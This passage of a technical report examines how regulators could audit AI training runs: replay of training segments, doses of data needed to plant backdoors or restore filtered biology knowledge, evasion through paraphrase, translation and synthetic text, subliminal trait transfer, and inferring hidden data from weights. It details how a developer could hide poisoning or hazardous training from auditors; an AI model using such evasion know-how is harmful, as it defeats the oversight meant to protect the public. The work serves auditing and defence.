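These figures also assume that the developer cannot tamper with the program. Liu and Sharma hide the parts that choose and sign the checks inside an obfuscated virtual machine, a program made hard to understand or alter. They assume that the developer cannot copy, change or imitate it. An AI agent given the software and eight hours failed to produce a false certificate, but Liu and Sharma do not present this test as a full security audit. A large AI company would have far more time and expertise, as well as full control of the machines that run the program. Liu and Sharma describe a more secure version based on cryptographic proofs of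 computation, but they chose the obfuscated program because it is faster.

### When checking costs more than training

*SciCheck* instead has the verifier do most of the computation. The verifier first trains its own full reference model. It uses the statistics from that run to learn what honest training looks like, and replays parts of the run to set the tolerance. It then replays ten randomly chosen 50-step segments of the submitted run. Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model once, which would be infeasible for a frontier model.

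Nearly all of that money goes to the reference run, while replaying the ten segments takes less than 1.5 seconds. Replay accounted for most of the successful detections. It caught every case in which the trainer had invented half of the run, but when the trainer had invented a tenth, 31% to 49% of the false runs passed. A trainer who tampered with only one segment would be caught 1.5% to 12% of the time, despite the cost of the full reference run.

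## How little hazardous data is enough, compared with how little an audit can detect

Whether replay is good enough for an audit depends on how much hazardous text a developer would have to hide. If a model needs billions of tokens to learn dangerous knowledge, even a crude audit will probably detect the training, but if it needs only a few hundred documents, the developer can fit them into a single update. Researchers study the question with safer stand-ins, such as general virology, ordinary medicine or a planted trigger phrase, and their estimates differ by a factor of several thousand.

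### Restoring knowledge that a filter removed

*Deep Ignorance* provides the most direct evidence on biological threats. It trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, in about 131,000 updates of 4.2 million tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered data, and another on data from which a strong filter had removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 blocked terms. The filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage.

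The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and reverse genetics, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the strongly filtered one 35%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, they scored 36% and 24%. Guessing gives 25%, so even the unfiltered model had only modest knowledge for filtering to remove.

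To see how easily this knowledge would return, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 scientific papers about the missing topics. They made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 small updates. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on this scale, which was more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training could withstand.

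The 305 million tokens are about 0.055% of the original run's total. At the pretraining batch size, they would fill 73 of its 131,000 updates.

This was the largest amount tested in the experiment, and it is not a minimum for restoring the knowledge. The researchers expect that other attacks could recover more of it from the filtered models. A developer that mixes the papers into pretraining might also need fewer tokens, because the learning rate there peaks at 15 times the rate used in the fine-tuning. The researchers consider collecting the texts a serious obstacle for outsiders, but a developer that has filtered its data already has the texts it removed.

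The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and fine-tuning combined with such passages defeated every defense in the study. If a model can search for documents, a smaller amount of hidden hazardous training data may be enough to make it dangerous.

### What a leaky filter lets through

The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how much relevant data each model trained on during pretraining. In tests, the blocklist caught about 98% of relevant documents. A narrower filter, which used a classifier to review the documents the blocklist flagged, removed 0.94% of the 410 million documents in the main stage. If that is close to the real share of relevant documents, the unfiltered model trained on about 3.9 million of them, or 5 billion tokens at average length. The strongly filtered model would have trained on the 2% that the blocklist missed,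 about 80,000 documents or 100 million tokens, and it still scored no better than chance in the harder format.

For a model of this size, 100 million scattered tokens appear too few, while 5 billion produce modest knowledge. The estimate is rough because the texts that a keyword list misses are probably less technical than those it catches.

Small fragments can matter, however. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving related subjects such as biology. When they removed whole medical documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens instead reduced the equivalent compute to less than one 7,000th. Medical passages inside unrelated documents probably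 account for part of the difference. They also cite the earlier example of GPT-2, which picked up some French from short quotations in English pages.

An honest developer's filter will therefore miss some hazardous text, so a few such passages in the declared data are only weak evidence of deception.

### A far smaller dose for medical text

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained models on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on papers from the medical database PubMed until its loss on unseen PubMed text matched that of an unfiltered model.

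| Weights | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 130,000 | 0.006% |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 120,000 | 0.003% |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 120,000 | 0.001% |
| 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 100,000 | 0.0005% |

The largest model needed about 1/3,000 of the tokens used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Much of this gap probably comes from how the two teams measured recovery. A model's loss on medical papers falls when it picks up their style and vocabulary, even if it learns few facts. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and had no extra training on PubMed papers. A recovered loss is therefore weaker evidence of dangerous knowledge than correct answers to questions.

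The trend across model sizes is more worrying for an auditor, because the largest model trained on nine times as much text as the smallest but needed slightly fewer tokens to recover. If that number stays constant while training runs grow, the developer has to hide a shrinking share of the run. When Glarou and Jaggi periodically trained the model to get worse at medical text during pretraining, the number of tokens the largest model needed rose, but only to 2.09 million.

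### A few hundred documents for a planted trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted one by adding documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase is followed by gibberish. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, half of them on about 20 tokens per weight and the rest on about 10 or 40.

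With 250 such documents scattered at random through the training data, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The larger models trained on much more clean text, which might have diluted the effect, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

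Souly and colleagues also tested whether the placement of the documents matters. They continued training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they packed more of the altered text into each batch, the model needed more examples in total. They suspect that the model has to see altered text in several successive training steps, and that dense packing uses up the examples in too few steps.

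In the extreme case, they trained the model on batches made up entirely of altered text. The trigger worked reliably after four such batches, whether they came a quarter of the way through training, halfway or near the end. Four batches contain 4,096 sequences, or about 8.4 million tokens. That is 20 times the amount used in the gibberish experiment, which tested a different behavior, but it affects only four updates. Later training on clean data weakened the trigger slowly. On eight standard benchmarks, a model with the backdoor scored within about one percentage point of the original, so ordinary testing would not have revealed it.

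More complicated behavior seems to take more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts to make a model acting as an agent take a harmful action when its input contains a trigger. The altered text made up 0.1% of the training data, more than 600 times its share for the largest model in the gibberish experiment. In one test, a model with 4 billion weights carried out the action at most about 16% of the time, and a different design for the altered text almost never worked.

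A model's preferences shift more gradually as the dose increases. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested the effect of adding fake public comments that favored one option over another. In a model with 65 million weights, the preference for that option rose by 3 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, by 9.5 points at 0.01%, and by 18.6 points at 0.1%.

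### Why broad knowledge takes more text

All 250 documents in the gibberish experiment teach the same association. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen would need to learn many different facts, and each would have to appear in its training data often enough to be learned.

Estimates of how often a fact must appear in training data for a model to learn it vary widely. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports on models with 360 million weights that had invented facts inserted into their training data. Accuracy on questions about these facts rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000. But *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked real facts, found that a model with about 1 billion weights learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times.

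How well a model learns a fact also depends on how much the wording varies. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeating a single statement of a fact with presenting it in varied forms. Models trained on repetition often gave only roughly right answers when they had to apply the fact, and models trained on varied examples could use it better. A model may therefore learn less from a few documents copied many times than the number of exposures suggests.

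Suppose a hazardous skill depends on 1,000 facts, and each 1,000-token document contains ten of them. The amount of hazardous data required then depends on how many times the model must see each fact to learn it.

| Exposures per fact | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 million |

The numbers of facts and of facts per document are invented, and practical skill involves more than recalling facts. Still, the calculation shows why we cannot simply apply a result on triggers to broad competence, and how much its outcome depends on the model's efficiency.

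### The smallest additions that replay has caught

For GPT-2, the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues caught by replay was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. For the small Pythia model, it was 1/32 of a segment, or about 66 million tokens if the segment had the usual 1,000 steps. The next table compares these amounts with the doses. It uses an assumed 1,000 tokens per document where the researchers counted only tokens.

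| | Tokens | Documents | Share of the run | Updates affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doses** | | | | |
| Gibberish trigger, 13 billion weights | 420,000 | 250 | 0.00016% | up to 250 |
| German trigger in full batches, 6.9 billion weights | 8.4 million | 4,096 sequences | 0.003% | 4 |
| Largest fine-tuning dose in *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million | 24,453 papers, used twice | 0.055% | 73 if packed into pretraining batches |
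| **Additions detected by replay** | | | | |
| GPT-2 | 25 million | 25,000 | 0.28% | 50 if packed into full batches |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 66 million | 66,000 | 0.02% | 31 if packed into full batches |

The GPT-2 addition contains about 60 times as many tokens as the dose for the gibberish trigger, but only a twelfth as many as the dose that filtered models resisted. As a share of the training run, it is five times the dose that filtered models resisted. The token comparison is more informative if the necessary dose does not grow with the run, as the results on triggers and on medical loss suggest.

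The true detection limits may be lower, because these were the smallest additions tested. But Choi and colleagues say that their method does not cover small additions and cannot detect inserted backdoors. Exact replay would detect an addition of any size, but only if the auditor repeated an update that used the added data.

### Two hidden additions to a frontier run

A hypothetical frontier model is trained on 10 trillion tokens in 500,000 updates of 20 million tokens each. The developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, dividing the training into 500 segments of 20 billion tokens each. The auditor can repeat only 1% of the training.

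First, suppose the developer hides the 250 trigger documents in one batch, where they take up about 2% of the space. If the auditor can check individual updates, as in the system by Liu and Sharma, checking a random 1% of them gives a 1% chance of catching the update from this batch. If the auditor has only ordinary checkpoints and replays five whole segments, the chance of replaying the one with this batch is also 1%. In that case, the replay also has to be exact, because the documents make up only 0.002% of their segment and noise would easily hide their effect.

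One update might not be enough to plant the trigger. If the developer needed four, as in the Pythia experiment, checking 1% of updates would catch it 3.9% of the time. If it scattered the documents over 250 updates, the same check would catch it 92% of the time. A careful developer would therefore concentrate the documents in a few updates, even though that requires more text.

A developer trying to hide even 300 million tokens of hazardous papers could fit them into 15 updates, because frontier batches are so large. The auditor's chance of detecting them depends on how thinly the developer has to spread the papers across updates for the model to learn from them.

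| Hidden share of each affected batch | Updates affected | Chance that checking 1% of updates finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 14% |
| 10% | 150 | 78% |
| 1% | 1,500 | over 99.99% |

The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* took thousands of small updates, so it does not show how much a model would learn from 15 very large ones. The result for dense triggers suggests that packing is inefficient, but a developer with plenty of hazardous text could compensate by using more of it.

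An auditor who has only checkpoints is in a weaker position. Even 1,500 consecutive updates could fit into two segments, and a random sample of five segments would include at least one of those two only about 2% of the time. If the developer spread the same updates evenly over the whole run, every segment would contain three of them, and exactly replaying any one segment would reveal them. Noisy replay might miss them, because the hidden text would make up only 0.003% of each segment's tokens, about a thousandth of the smallest share that Choi and colleagues tested.

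Packing all 300 million tokens into a single segment would not make them obvious either, because they would make up only 1.5% of it, about half the smallest share tested. If the detection limit depends on the share of a segment, the equivalent of the GPT-2 addition would be 1 billion tokens here.

### Which hidden training falls on each side

Random replay can't reliably catch training that inserts a backdoor or teaches a small number of specific facts, because the developer can confine it to a few updates. By contrast, the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* gained its modest knowledge from roughly 5 billion tokens. These would fill 250 whole batches in the frontier run, and checking 1% of updates would catch at least one of them 92% of the time. If the developer packed all 250 into one segment, they would make up a quarter of it, which should produce a visible jump in the weights.

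Exact replay would probably detect a few hundred million hazardous tokens if the developer mixed them thinly into ordinary batches across the run, but not if it packed them into one segment that the auditor skipped. The auditor can improve its odds of catching them by always replaying the last segments, because a developer that wants the knowledge to last has a reason to add it late. In the Hubble experiments, models forgot passages inserted only in the first quarter of training.

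Applying these doses to frontier models is a large extrapolation. The biggest model in the trigger experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the text in the imagined run. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to altered data changes with model size and progress through training, so a dose measured at one size and stage may not hold at another.

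Later training may also undo part of the effect. In the propaganda experiment, instruction tuning left about 40% of the shift in the smallest model but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights. In tests by Souly and colleagues, further training removed the triggers they had planted. These results suggest that a developer of a frontier model might need to use more hazardous data or add it later in training.

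Other evidence suggests that less data could be enough. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, and a frontier model already trained on extensive permitted biology may need only the missing details. In the calculation with 1,000 facts, reducing the necessary exposures from 1,000 to 10 cuts the hidden text from five full frontier batches to a twentieth of a batch.

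## Experiments on reworded, translated and synthetic versions of excluded text

A developer that promised to keep 25,000 pathogen texts out of training could use another model to rewrite them, then train on the rewrites. What an auditor can find depends on whether the developer declares the rewrites.

If the developer leaves the rewrites out of the transcript, this is ordinary data addition, which replay can expose however the text is worded. An auditor who relies on memorization scores will find it harder to detect, because the regulator has copies only of the originals, which the model never trained on.

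If the developer lists the rewrites of the excluded text among its five million documents, the transcript is true, so the seed matches, the documents show normal memorization jumps, and replay reproduces every checkpoint. Only inspecting the corpus can reveal what the documents contain. The developer's promise to exclude that text may even be literally correct, since the original files never entered training. A regulator would therefore have to write the rule to cover content rather than particular documents.

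### How much of a trace a paraphrase leaves

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy of a passage adds to a model's memory of the original. They generated 100-token passages, added each one to the training data with several altered copies, and continued training four small models. They then calculated how many exact copies would have made the passage equally easy to recognize as training data. The table gives the results for one model with 1.3 billion weights.

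| Altered copy | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Memorization depends much more on wording than on meaning. Replacing 15 tokens at random badly damages the sense of a passage, yet such a copy contributed more to memorization than any paraphrase. Among the paraphrases, GPT-4o's contributed the most, probably because they changed the least. They kept about 73 of the 100 tokens on average, while Llama's kept 37.

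These figures allow a rough estimate of how many documents an audit would need. In the OLMo experiment by Banaei and colleagues, 87 matched pairs of documents were enough for an 80% chance of detection when the reference was an earlier checkpoint. If a paraphrase leaves 0.13 to 0.34 of the usual trace, the auditor needs 9 to 59 times as many pairs, or about 750 to 5,100. A regulator who held all 25,000 pathogen texts might therefore detect training on a single paraphrase of each. The estimate assumes that the ratios carry over to a difference in loss. It also ignores that the models in Shilov and colleagues' experiment had seen each original once, while a model trained only on rewrites would not have seen the originals.

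Near-copies in permitted data make the result harder to interpret. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, for variants of passages that still occurred 1,000 times word for word. They estimated that each passage had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. If permitted web pages quote or adapt a hazardous text in this way, the model will predict the text well without any hidden training.

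Near-copies can also hide real training on the original. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) scored each document by how much more accurate a model was on it after training with it than without it. To estimate these scores, they trained 400 models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Documents with many near-duplicates had low scores because leaving one out made little difference while the others remained. Two almost identical articles about stock options scored about 0.036, compared with 0.65 for an unusual article in capital letters.

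### Facts that survive rewording

Rewording weakens the trace an auditor looks for, but the model may still learn the facts. Wei and colleagues tested this in their Hubble project by pretraining models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on paraphrases of invented biographies. Their original experiment had repeated a biography up to 256 times. For this test, they replaced the identical copies with the same number of different paraphrases, each of which kept every personal detail.

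When given the rest of a biography and asked to choose a missing detail from a list, the larger model was right 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on identical copies. But when the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on many paraphrases did better than the one trained on many identical copies, apparently because it had learned the facts in a form that was easier to use in a new context.

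Wei and colleagues also trained the models on paraphrased questions and answers from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, but both models did no better than guessing on the original questions. These were weak models for such a test, and a model trained on the same amount of ordinary text scored only about 28%, where guessing gives 25%. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a stronger model would learn from reworded text.

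### Training in one language, testing in another

Translation changes nearly every token, so it should remove most of the trace in the original wording. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion weights, on test questions translated into one of seven languages. They then tested the models on the English originals and checked whether the models could reproduce the English answer choices, a common sign that a model has memorized a test. The table shows the results for the larger model.

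| | No test questions in training | Trained on English questions | Trained on translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 64% | 98% | 65–81% |
| MMLU, choices reproduced | 10% | 73% | 2–5% |
| MathQA, correct answers | 42% | 98% | 82–95% |
| MathQA, choices reproduced | 8% | 45% | 5–8% |

Scores rose in every language on these two tests, most of all on mathematics, while the memorization check gave lower readings than it did for the clean model. On a third test, of science questions, some translations lowered the score. Yao and colleagues suspect that poor translation was the cause.

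Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) found the same mismatch using token probabilities, which are closer to what an auditor of checkpoints would use. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, they fine-tuned four models on Arabic translations of MMLU questions. Accuracy on the English questions rose in all four, from 58% to 69% in one and from 55% to 58% in another, but a membership test on the English wording performed no better than guessing for any of them.

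Abbas and colleagues then asked each question in English, Arabic and French and counted how often the model gave the same answer in all three. For one model, this share rose from 9% when the training data included none of the translated questions to 80% when it included half of them. But for the model whose accuracy had improved most, the share changed only modestly. A model can also answer consistently because it understands the question in all three languages. The researchers therefore offer the method as a diagnostic, not as proof of training.

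*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) showed models excerpts from 20 books in ten languages, including new translations into languages such as Yoruba and Maithili. The models could often recall the books even when their training data contained no direct translation. An auditor could translate the suspect texts and score those versions too, but the developer's translations would be worded differently, so the signal would be weaker, as it is with a paraphrase.

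### Searching the declared data by meaning

For declared rewrites, the auditor has to find hazardous content among millions or billions of documents. Matching exact passages is not enough, because reworded passages would be missed. For example, they would not match the hashes in Liu and Sharma's certificates.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tried a search by meaning on the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They wanted to find reworded versions of test questions, and they proceeded in three steps:

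1. They used a language model to turn each piece of training text and each test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. For each test question, they picked out the training texts with the most similar embeddings.
3. They asked another language model whether each of these texts posed the same task as the question, or a more general version of it.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of an Olmo model's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one equivalent in the training data, as did 76% of the problems in a harder set from programming competitions. The Olmo team had filtered test questions out of the training data in the usual way. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied the filters that several companies have published, no single filter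 removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they had found.

Equivalent versions of a text can teach a model as much as the original. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half of a set of long reasoning puzzles and tested it on both halves. Training on exact copies raised its accuracy from 66% to about 87%, and training on newly written puzzles with the same logical structure raised it to between 86% and 88%. Training on texts that merely had similar embeddings made almost no difference. Because the experiment used reasoning puzzles, we cannot infer from it how well a model would learn facts about pathogens from rewritten text.

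Such a search takes a manageable amount of compute. Computing the embeddings took about two days on eight chips. At roughly four bytes per token, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is about 150 times larger and would take about 2,500 chip-days, far less compute than training a frontier model.

Errors by the language model that judged the matches are a bigger problem. It recognized at least 96% of fully equivalent pairs, but missed 17% to 30% of pairs whose tasks only partly matched, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. If the auditor of the small run compared each of the 25,000 pathogen texts with its 100 closest matches, there would be 2.5 million pairs to judge. An error rate of 5.5% would produce up to 137,500 false alarms, even if the developer had been honest. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the positive results. An auditor would need to do the same,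 probably with biologists checking the matches that remained.

Equivalent texts are also harder to identify in biology than in programming, where two exercises are the same if one solution works for both. A hazardous protocol may share most of its content with a permitted textbook, and a developer may split the dangerous part among several rewritten documents, none of which closely matches the original.

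### Text written by another model

Developers now train on large amounts of text written by other models, so a corpus full of synthetic documents would not look suspicious. If a model that knows the excluded material writes textbook chapters about it, the chapters are loose paraphrases that a search by meaning can still find.

Membership tests work much the same way on synthetic text as on other text, provided that the auditor has the synthetic text. In one evaluation of their method, Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on part of Cosmopedia, a collection of educational texts that a language model wrote from excerpts of web pages, and used the remaining texts for comparison. Their method tests whether the model trained on a generated text, not whether it learned from the web page behind that text, which is what a regulator with only the original pathogen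 texts would want to know.

In the extreme case, the synthetic text contains nothing that a reader could recognize. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection with the trait. They gave a teacher model a preference for a certain animal, had it generate data, and removed every reference to the animal from the data. A student model trained on the data acquired the preference.

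Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation. Under certain conditions, if teacher and student have the same starting weights, training on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change that gave the teacher its preference. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that a developer would need a closely related teacher.

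Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is not strictly necessary. They used small Pythia and OLMo models, which let them vary the starting weights, data order and training data separately. Each teacher learned to prefer an animal and then generated sequences of numbers. The student trained on these, while control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The researchers measured the probability the student assigned to the animal's name when a prompt asked for a favorite.

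| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
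| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last column includes only students that exceeded every control, so it overstates the typical effect where few students did. Transfer between unrelated models still occurred far more often than chance would explain, and in a few runs it was large. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

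Tang and colleagues also tried to find out what in the numbers carried the preference. They generated new sequences at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Within the same model, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An auditor might therefore notice some of this data by its unusual statistics, although the researchers did not test detection.

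In a second set of experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as many developers now do when they train one model to imitate another. The student wrote the text itself, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The training data here includes the teacher's probabilities as well as the documents, so a transcript that listed only the documents would be incomplete, and an auditor could not replay the updates from it.

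All these experiments transferred simple preferences, mostly for animals, with fewer tests on trees and colors. None transferred hazardous technical knowledge. A preference can appear as a higher probability for a few words, whereas a laboratory protocol consists of many specific facts in a particular order. It is unknown whether number sequences or other unrelated text could convey that much, and these results give no evidence that a developer could do it today.

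### Declaring where synthetic text came from

Since reading the data may not be enough, a regulator could require developers to declare the model and prompt used to generate each synthetic document. Engineers have made text generation repeatable, so an auditor with access to the model could regenerate a sample of the documents and compare it with the declared text. A developer who had produced the documents by rewriting pathogen texts could pass this check only by declaring prompts that contain those texts, because false prompts would produce different documents.

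The auditor would also need to know what the teacher, the model that generated the text, had trained on. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how their own training documents had expressed them. Testing the teacher's behavior is therefore a poor substitute for its training transcript. If another model wrote part of the teacher's data, the auditor needs a transcript for that model too. The chain may lead to another company's model, for which no transcript exists, or to unlabeled web pages generated by an unknown model.

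### Testing the finished model for the knowledge

An auditor can also test whether the model can answer questions about the excluded material, regardless of the wording or source of the training data. This approach covers paraphrases, translations and synthetic textbooks. In both translation experiments, accuracy on the English questions rose even though the usual signs of memorization were missing.

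An auditor cannot tell from a good score how the model acquired the knowledge. The model may have worked out the answers from permitted biology texts, or learned them from passages that an honest filter missed. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second test from the same field alongside the main one. If the model does unusually well on questions about the excluded documents but not on comparable questions about other biology, it more likely trained on some version of those documents.

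Comparing a model's answers to original and reworded questions is less informative. A much lower score on the reworded questions could mean that the model had memorized the originals. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording affects answers in both directions, so some apparent memorization may be sensitivity to phrasing.

A poor score is also weak evidence that the developer is honest, even if the developer has not trained the model to withhold what it has learned. Wei and colleagues prompted two models to complete biographies that both had learned from the same paraphrases. The model with 8 billion weights could produce the personal details, but the smaller model could not.

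## Experiments that infer hidden data from the checkpoints themselves

Replay can show an auditor that a training record is false, but not what the developer really trained on. Questioning the finished model helps only if the auditor thinks to ask about the right subject. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the data from the weights by comparing a model before and after some training. Nearly all of their experiments concern fine-tuning, where datasets are small and often about one subject.

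### Choosing documents that fit the change in weights

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, assumed that an investigator has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning but none of the fine-tuning data. Their method, SELECT, searches a public collection for texts that would have moved the weights in the same direction:

1. The fine-tuned model labels every candidate text, for example with a news topic.
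2. The investigator computes the gradient for each labeled text at the original weights. Training on the text would move the weights the opposite way.
3. The investigator picks texts one at a time so that their combined update points from the original weights toward the fine-tuned ones.

The score for a set of texts is

score = sum over the texts of (−gradient) · (new weights − old weights)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose fine-tuning moved two weights by (−0.3, −0.4). A text with a gradient of (3, 4) scores 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, and a text with a gradient of (4, −3) scores 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Simply taking the texts with the highest individual scores worked worse than choosing at random, because those texts were too much alike. Gradients also change during training, so Morris and colleagues repeated the calculation at artificial checkpoints, which they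 made by mixing the old and new weights.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights to classify texts. They then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, trained a fresh copy of the model on them, and measured its accuracy on the original task.

| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
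| DBPedia (14 kinds of article) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The chosen passages were useful substitutes for the true data but did not resemble it much. On a measure of the distance in meaning between two sets of texts, the chosen passages were 1.07 from the AG News data, compared with 1.11 for random passages and 0.685 for real examples from the data. Research on forging suggests we should expect this, since many different batches can move the weights in the same way.

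The result also depends on which candidate texts are in the collection. When the candidates were movie reviews, accuracy on news topics was only 36%. When Morris and colleagues mixed the true fine-tuning texts into the candidates, accuracy and similarity both rose with the share of true texts. A regulator could therefore add its copies of the pathogen texts to the candidates and check whether SELECT favors them.

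*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tried to estimate the share of the fine-tuning data that came from each of several known domains. It created 15 artificial checkpoints between the original and fine-tuned weights. At each one, it measured how strongly training on sample texts from each domain would move the model toward the fine-tuned weights. A small neural network, trained on other models with known data mixtures, then converted these measurements into estimated shares.

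They tested this on four datasets, treating each category (such as a news topic) as a domain. The table gives the average error per domain in percentage points.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Testing sample texts one by one for membership | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP with real checkpoints | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| WARP with artificial checkpoints | 4.6 | 10.4 |

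Real checkpoints did worse than artificial ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to noise in the real training path, so an auditor's long series of checkpoints may not help here. The errors are also too large to detect the pathogen texts in the small run, where they make up about 5% of segment 7. WARP can only divide the data among listed domains, so the auditor would have to list pathogens as a domain and supply sample texts. BERT and GPT-2 are small, old models, and Huang and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

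### Reading the subject from activations

Some methods require no guess about the subject of the hidden data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each sample, subtracted the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each position.

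They interpreted these averages in two ways. One technique identifies the tokens that a difference makes more likely. The other adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generates text, which pushes the output toward the fine-tuning data. When a model that had learned false facts about baking was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it responded with a method for baking a cake.

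Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Most had learned invented facts, and others had learned to give bad advice or hide a secret word. An AI agent that saw the activation results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without those results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the activation results identified details less often, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

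One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The agent identified the preference from the activation results alone. So comparing checkpoints can reveal at least a simple preference that nobody could find by reading the training data.

The trace probably comes from overfitting. If every document is about baking, a constant push toward baking lowers the loss on all of them. That push raises the loss on ordinary documents, and Minder and colleagues found that mixing them in weakened the trace. One ordinary document for every ten about the invented facts was enough to weaken it clearly. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject. Two of the three models in this experiment still learned the invented facts fairly well, so a developer could weaken the trace this way without giving up much of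 what it wanted the model to learn. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

### Reading hidden text from predictions

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, handled diluted data better by comparing the two models' predictions. At each position in a collection of ordinary text, they listed the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counted which tokens appeared on these lists most often. They tested mixtures with up to two ordinary documents for each one on the hidden subject. At every ratio, their method produced more relevant tokens than the activation method, and an agent described the subject better from those tokens. In a separate test on models with planted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

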